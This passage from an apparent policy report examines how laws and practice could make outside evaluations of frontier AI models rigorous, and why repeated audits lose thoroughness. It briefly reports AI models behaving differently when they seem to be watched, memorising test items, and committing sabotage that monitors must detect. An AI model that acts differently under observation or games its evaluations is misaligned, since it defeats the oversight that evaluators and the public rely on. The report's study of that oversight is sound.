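A developer could also ignore some findings without an automatic penalty. The draft provides for fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, or misrepresenting the results, but not for leaving a fault unfixed. The director could, however, write rules requiring some corrections. The attorney general could seek a court order against a developer that broke its own published framework, and that order might stop a release the framework forbade. A fine alone might not stop the release, which in the earlier invented example brought in $10 million a day, ten times the maximum daily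 fine for one violation.

One clause could undermine the rest. It bars any government from regulating a company on the basis of information the company gave the testing centre under the section that creates the centre. The drafters presumably did not mean to protect audit reports, since the same section makes the director responsible for reviewing audits and referring violations for enforcement, but a developer's lawyers could still argue that the clause covers those reports.

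The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not those that apply once a developer has deployed one. The Illinois audit covers both stages, so courts would probably have to decide how much of it still applied. The federal audits would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audit might take a year to happen, developers could be freed from those state rules in exchange for only about two years of audits.

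### The rules along the four-step chain

| Instrument | Who chooses the evaluator | In scope | Found | Reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No evaluator required | Risks covered by the developer's framework | Depends on the developer | Published frameworks and model reports; incidents go to the state | State can penalise violations |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer | Compliance with framework duties; internal controls | Expert auditor, once a year | Summary and redacted report published within 30 days | Attorney general can enforce; no block on release |
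| EU code of practice, voluntary | Developer | Systemic risks | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Reports to the AI Office; public summaries at most | Developer promises not to proceed if risk is unacceptable |
| EU AI Act, powers since August 2026 | Commission | Models on the EU market | Access can include source code | To the Commission | Commission can fine, restrict or withdraw |
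| US executive order, voluntary | Federal government | Advanced models, with a focus on cybersecurity | 30 days before release | Framework unpublished | Developer decides |
| White House accord, voluntary | Developer | Whether internal controls work | No minimum access or time | To a board committee | Board committee oversees fixes |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Framework's adequacy and the developer's compliance | Unredacted records, staff and systems, every six months | To the federal director; public sees combined summaries | Written response; fines for obstruction; possible court orders |

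These rules could reinforce one another. Illinois has little power over a release, but it will make audit reports public. The European Commission can restrict a model but needs grounds to evaluate it, and an Illinois audit of the developer that exposed a serious weakness in 2028 could provide them. This would work only if the redacted report kept enough detail to show what was wrong.

### Hiring audits in New York City

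New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits of software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though the employer might then face a discrimination lawsuit.

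In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

Those low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can override conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at each recommendation can decide its tool is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. If 5% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean almost full compliance. If half did, compliance would be about 9%.

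Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the good scores. A high pass rate is even weaker evidence of fairness than usual when the organisations being audited can drop out.

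The state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline were sent to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

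Larger fines would have done little about this, because the city was missing most of the likely violations among the companies it checked. The penalties could already have added up to a substantial sum, since each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An AI audit law should define its coverage by facts that outsiders can verify. The revenue and computing thresholds in the state laws do this much better, although a developer still has considerable discretion over what its framework covers.

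### Audits of large online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the coverage problem because the Commission names the platforms and search engines that must comply, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the Act limits the other services the auditor can sell to the platform. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several of the overall opinions were negative.

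Those negative opinions are good evidence that auditors will criticise the client who pays them, at least when the law defines the questions and requires publication. They are harder to interpret as judgments of the platforms, because under the Commission's audit rules, failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a minor defect in its advertising archive could therefore get the same overall result as one that ignored a serious risk to children, and readers have to look at the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

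A platform that receives a negative opinion must respond, but it isn't automatically fined. Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, it must adopt a report setting out what it will do about them, or explain why it won't follow them and what it will do instead. This resembles the public response to findings that would help in AI evaluation. A platform can still give a weak explanation, and the Commission then has to decide whether to pursue it.

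In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. So the audits did not start this case, though they may have given the regulator useful evidence in other cases.

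### Compulsory or voluntary?

The usual objection to compulsory audits is that they become box-ticking. A law has to define the audit in terms a court can apply, and companies then learn to satisfy the definition. Local Law 144, for example, reduced bias to a few ratios and set no consequence for a bad result.

The risk is greater for frontier AI because there is still no agreement on what makes a good audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it remains to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend to measure. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. A law that required a fixed checklist of today's tests could keep auditors running them long after models had learned to pass. Companies might also avoid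 looking for dangers that they would have to disclose.

Voluntary evaluation has so far gone deeper than mandatory evaluation. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to an employee's than any access the Illinois law is known to guarantee, and a developer that invites an evaluator in has less reason to obstruct it. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and developers that do volunteer can change their minds. The government's review window shrank from 90 days to 30 before the order was signed, and Apollo's dispute with OpenAI began because Apollo believed the agreed scope had shrunk.

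The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence on whether requiring audits turns them into box-ticking, and it suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters more. The law required audits of plants in both groups, but the audits were far more accurate in the group where plants no longer chose or paid their auditors and a second team checked the readings.

It makes sense for a law to set the conditions that developers have most reason to weaken, and to let evaluators choose the tests. The law could require an evaluation before each major release, guarantee evaluators access and a minimum time for testing, have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, and make the developer publish a response. Evaluators could change their methods as models change, and regulators could repeat some of their work. Voluntary programmes could still go further than the legal minimum.

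A legal minimum would also ease Anthropic's concern that some safety promises make sense only if rivals match them. A company that holds back a model because of an evaluator's warning takes a smaller commercial risk if its competitors face the same evaluation. But developers in countries without the rule could still release their models first.

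## Keeping repeated evaluations from becoming routine

Laws and contracts can require an outside evaluation before every major release, but they can't easily make evaluators do the tenth as carefully as the first. Checks can get worse without anyone bribing or threatening the people who do them, because those people rarely find anything, get tired, come to know the place they are checking, and start to repeat what they did last time. Researchers have measured several of these effects in cancer screening, restaurant inspections and factory audits.

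### Rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

The same thing seems to happen to experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Each case went to one radiologist, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three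 hours and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought every patient was real, so the rarity of cancer is the more likely explanation.

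People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting something. Feedback can make this worse. In an experiment by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, 2026), people missed more road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find apparently made them more reluctant to report a hazard. AI evaluators get a weaker version of this feedback each time a model they approved causes no visible harm.

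Inattention and haste also contribute to missed targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. An earlier study, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that many misses were hasty answers that people could correct if given the chance. However, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that this chance did not help in more difficult searches. Reading an AI agent's transcripts for signs of sabotage is presumably a difficult search, so a chance to correct answers may not help there either.

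Serious misbehaviour by AI models can be far rarer than cancer in a screening clinic. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts turned up four severe incidents. Evaluators may also see one kind of fault every day and another almost never. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference. Evaluators who see many jailbreaks and hardly any attempts at sabotage would likewise have less practice at recognising sabotage.

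Language models now do much of the first reading of transcripts, and they don't lose concentration over long periods as human readers do. But people decide how suspicious a transcript must be before the model flags it, and they will be tempted to raise that threshold if 99 in 100 flagged transcripts turn out to be harmless.

### Tired inspectors and familiar places

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections. 86 inspectors carried them out at 3,399 establishments in three American states, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018). Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. At that rate, an inspector four hours into the day's inspections would cite about 14% fewer.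 Inspectors also cited 5% fewer when a visit risked running past the end of their usual working day.

In the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel found no sign that inspectors cited fewer critical violations when they risked finishing late. The hours inspectors had already worked that day also had a smaller and less certain effect on citations of critical violations than of minor ones.

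Inspectors also cited about 1.7% more violations for each extra violation at the establishment they had visited just before, and about 8% more if that establishment had markedly deteriorated. An AI evaluator who has just spent a month testing a well-behaved model might likewise expect the next one to behave well.

Inspectors also find less at places they know. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, almost two more than inspectors who had been there before. After allowing for differences between inspectors and restaurants, Jin and Lee estimated that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit.

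They considered two main explanations. Restaurants may learn what an inspector cares about and clean that first, or inspectors may look everywhere on the first visit and later check mostly where they found problems before. The second explanation fitted the data much better. Bribery was unlikely because fines followed only 1.6% of inspections. Familiarity can therefore reduce what an inspector finds even if the inspector hasn't befriended the staff.

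Embedded AI evaluators may well become friends with the staff. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, who worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Friday will find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". That is plausible, but the size of the effect in AI evaluation is unknown. An evaluator who knows the staff may also hear about problems that a stranger would not.

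Factory audits suggest that an auditor's familiarity with a supplier matters less than who pays for the audit or whether the team includes both men and women. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Teams that included someone from the supplier's previous audit reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Teams reported 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams with more training also reported more.

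The two studies found opposite effects of experience. Factory audit teams reported more violations the longer their most experienced member had been in the job, though each extra year added less. Florida inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18–27% more violations than others. The type of work may explain the difference. Florida's inspectors go through a 55-item form, which a newly trained inspector can do thoroughly. Factory auditors have to work out whether a supplier uses child labour when the children are absent on the day of the audit. Evaluating a frontier model is more like the factory audit, so replacing experienced evaluators with keen beginners would probably be a mistake.

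### The surgical checklist in Ontario

A procedure that works in a few enthusiastic places can also lose its effect when everyone adopts it. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted a 19-item surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* cites these results as reductions of 47% and 36%. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that Britain and Canada later made such checklists compulsory.

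David Urbach and colleagues (2014) then compared deaths before and after hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists. Their study covered 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after it, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A 47% reduction would have meant about 355 fewer deaths in the second group, but the actual difference was about 64.

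The surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the surgical checklist failed in Ontario because staff had not really used it. Hospitals had reported almost universal use, but staff can tick the boxes without stopping to talk. His explanation is believable because a separate study, *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of 11,151 patients.

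But deaths fell significantly in that study, so incomplete use can't be the whole explanation. The eight-hospital study had no control group, so some of its improvement may have had other causes. Ontario's death rate also started lower, which left less room for improvement. Most studies have found some benefit from checklists, as *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* notes, though some have found no reduction in deaths or complications.

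A record that staff completed a procedure is poor evidence that they did it properly, whoever is right about Ontario. An AI developer could report that it had answered every item on an evaluator's questionnaire, much as the Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist. The evaluator would learn more by asking to see the work behind a few of the answers.

### Old tests, copied reports and faster releases

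Tests of AI models become easier for new models each year, as METR found with Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic found with its autonomy tests. Suppose the last model completed 38 of an evaluator's 40 tasks and the new one completes all 40. The new model could be slightly better or ten times as capable, and a reader couldn't tell which from the scores, because 40 is the maximum.

Tests can also leak into training data. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some families of models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The best models of the time showed little difference. Private tests are safer, but an evaluator who runs them on a developer's servers may leave copies in the developer's logs, which could end up in training data unless the contract forbids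 it.

A model may also learn to recognise an evaluator who keeps asking in the same way. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models identical tasks and varied only who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, while newer ones no longer did. Transluce didn't test whether reusing a set of prompts has the same effect, but it is sensible to assume that it might.

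Reusing the last report as a template saves evaluators time and makes results comparable, but it also preserves omissions. If an evaluator wrote its 30 questions for a chatbot, and the next model works in teams of agents that share a memory, the evaluator could answer all 30 without mentioning the shared memory. Like Florida's returning inspectors, it would be going back to the places where it found problems before.

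More frequent releases increase the temptation to copy from earlier evaluations. Six evaluators who each work 220 days a year have 1,320 person-days in total. The full list of tasks in the earlier staffing example took 128 person-days, so they could complete it for about ten releases a year. With 15 releases, they would have only 88 person-days for each and would have to drop some tasks. Building new tests is one of the easiest to drop.

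### What rotation can and can't do

Rotating inspectors addresses familiarity directly. Jin and Lee simulated randomly assigning inspectors within each Florida district, which would raise the share of visits by new inspectors from 27% to more than 80%. Detected violations would rise by 11% to 18%, depending on their type. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would raise detection by at least 12 times as much as rotation would, though some of that increase might come from needless strictness. The simulation leaves out practical burdens, such as extra travel.

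Financial auditing better shows the drawbacks of rotation when the work is complicated. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours in their first year, yet the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. A frontier AI company may release several models in three years. If evaluators took close to that long to learn its systems, replacing the whole team every year would mean the evaluators were always inexperienced.

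Replacing about a third of the team each year would be a reasonable compromise. It wouldn't eliminate the effect Short and colleagues found, since they counted any team with even one returning auditor. But a 4% loss is worth accepting to have someone who knows where the company keeps its logs. Two evaluation organisations could also swap subjects every second year, so each gets a fresh look at the other's area without leaving the company.

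### Surprise checks, second teams and known faults

The evidence for unannounced checks is weak. Short and colleagues estimated that surprise audits found 0.2 more violations than audits with several weeks' notice, and the difference could have been due to chance. In an AI company, unannounced checks would probably be most useful for seeing daily practice. For example, an evaluator could choose ten of the previous day's monitoring alerts and ask who had read them.

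Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, because samples of real use can show how often a known fault occurs, but to find new faults, evaluators still need to invent situations that no user has created yet.

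Evidence for using a second team is mixed. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher missed a rare target in Wolfe's experiments, the other tended to miss it too. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes laboratory tasks in which double reading and giving each searcher a different type of target both reduced misses. As with peer reviewers, a second team is more likely to help if it works differently from the first.

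There is better evidence for showing searchers more faults. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only this one raised detection. They had volunteers search 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted among them ten blocks of 40 images, half of which did. The volunteers got feedback only in those blocks. They missed no larger a share of targets in the ordinary images than in the blocks, but they raised more false alarms throughout.

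The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so Chen and Howe tried adding known targets continuously, so that 44% of images contained one. In two experiments, they compared one searcher working this way with the usual system of two searchers, keeping the workload equal. The known targets made people more willing to report something, which increased both detections and false alarms in the more realistic experiment. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

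AI evaluators may be able to accept false alarms if someone else checks each objection before it delays a release. A team could start each day by reading ten transcripts, five of which contain a known fault, and discussing the answers before turning to the real transcripts. This would take perhaps half an hour and would remind evaluators what the rarest faults look like. They could do the most important reading straight afterwards, before they get tired.

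### When to retire a test

A capability test stops being useful for comparing models once they all get nearly full marks. An evaluator could set a rule in advance, such as replacing any test on which three successive models have scored above 95%. The evaluator should run the old and new tests together at least once. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or a harder test.

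Safety tests are worth keeping even when they no longer distinguish between models. If every model refuses to help with a certain weapon and evaluators drop the test, nobody would notice if a later model began to help. Evaluators can vary the wording of these tests and run a random fifth of them on each model. The developer wouldn't know which ones to expect, and the evaluators would have time to write harder ones.

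### Indicators across successive reports

An outsider usually can't watch an evaluation, but could follow a few numbers from one report to the next if evaluators published them.

| Indicator | Possible sign of decay | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days spent | Falls while models become more complex | AI agents may be doing more of the work |
| Access requested and refused | Refusals rise, or requests fall | Refusals also fall when evaluators stop asking |
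| Findings per report | Falls steadily | The developer may have fixed its problems |
| Earlier findings left open | Rises | Some honest fixes take years, and a developer can close a finding without fixing it |
| Tests added or replaced | Falls towards zero | Rewording an easy test counts as a change |
| Tests with nearly full marks | Rises | For a safety test, full marks may be good news |

Time spent is an imperfect measure of thoroughness. In Ibanez and Toffel's study, inspectors on return visits stayed about 9% longer but cited about 11% fewer violations. A drop in violations is also ambiguous. Short and colleagues found that a supplier's second audit produced about 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth about 2.8 fewer. The suppliers may have improved, the auditors may have become less thorough, or both.

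The indicators are more informative together. The figures below come from two invented reports by the same evaluator on successive models from one developer.

| | Spring report | Autumn report |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days spent | 120 | 80 |
| Requests for access | 20 | 8 |
| Requests refused | 3 | 0 |
| Findings listed, including repeated ones | 12 | 5 |
| Findings from the previous report with no published fix | 2 of 10 | 7 of 12 |
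| Tests added or replaced | 14 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Tests on which the model scored above 95% | 10 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The evaluator got 17 of the things it asked for in spring but only eight in autumn, because it asked for much less. The number of tests with much room left to distinguish one model from another fell from 30 to nine. Yet the developer could truthfully announce in autumn that it had refused the evaluator nothing, that findings had fallen by more than half, and that its new model had passed more tests than ever.

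The fall from 12 findings to five could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven. Seven of the spring findings had no published fix, but the autumn report lists only five findings in total, so at least two of the seven are missing from it. Their absence is harder to explain. The developer may have fixed them without announcing it, or the evaluator may not have checked for them. A second team could find out in a few days by testing the autumn model for those seven faults.
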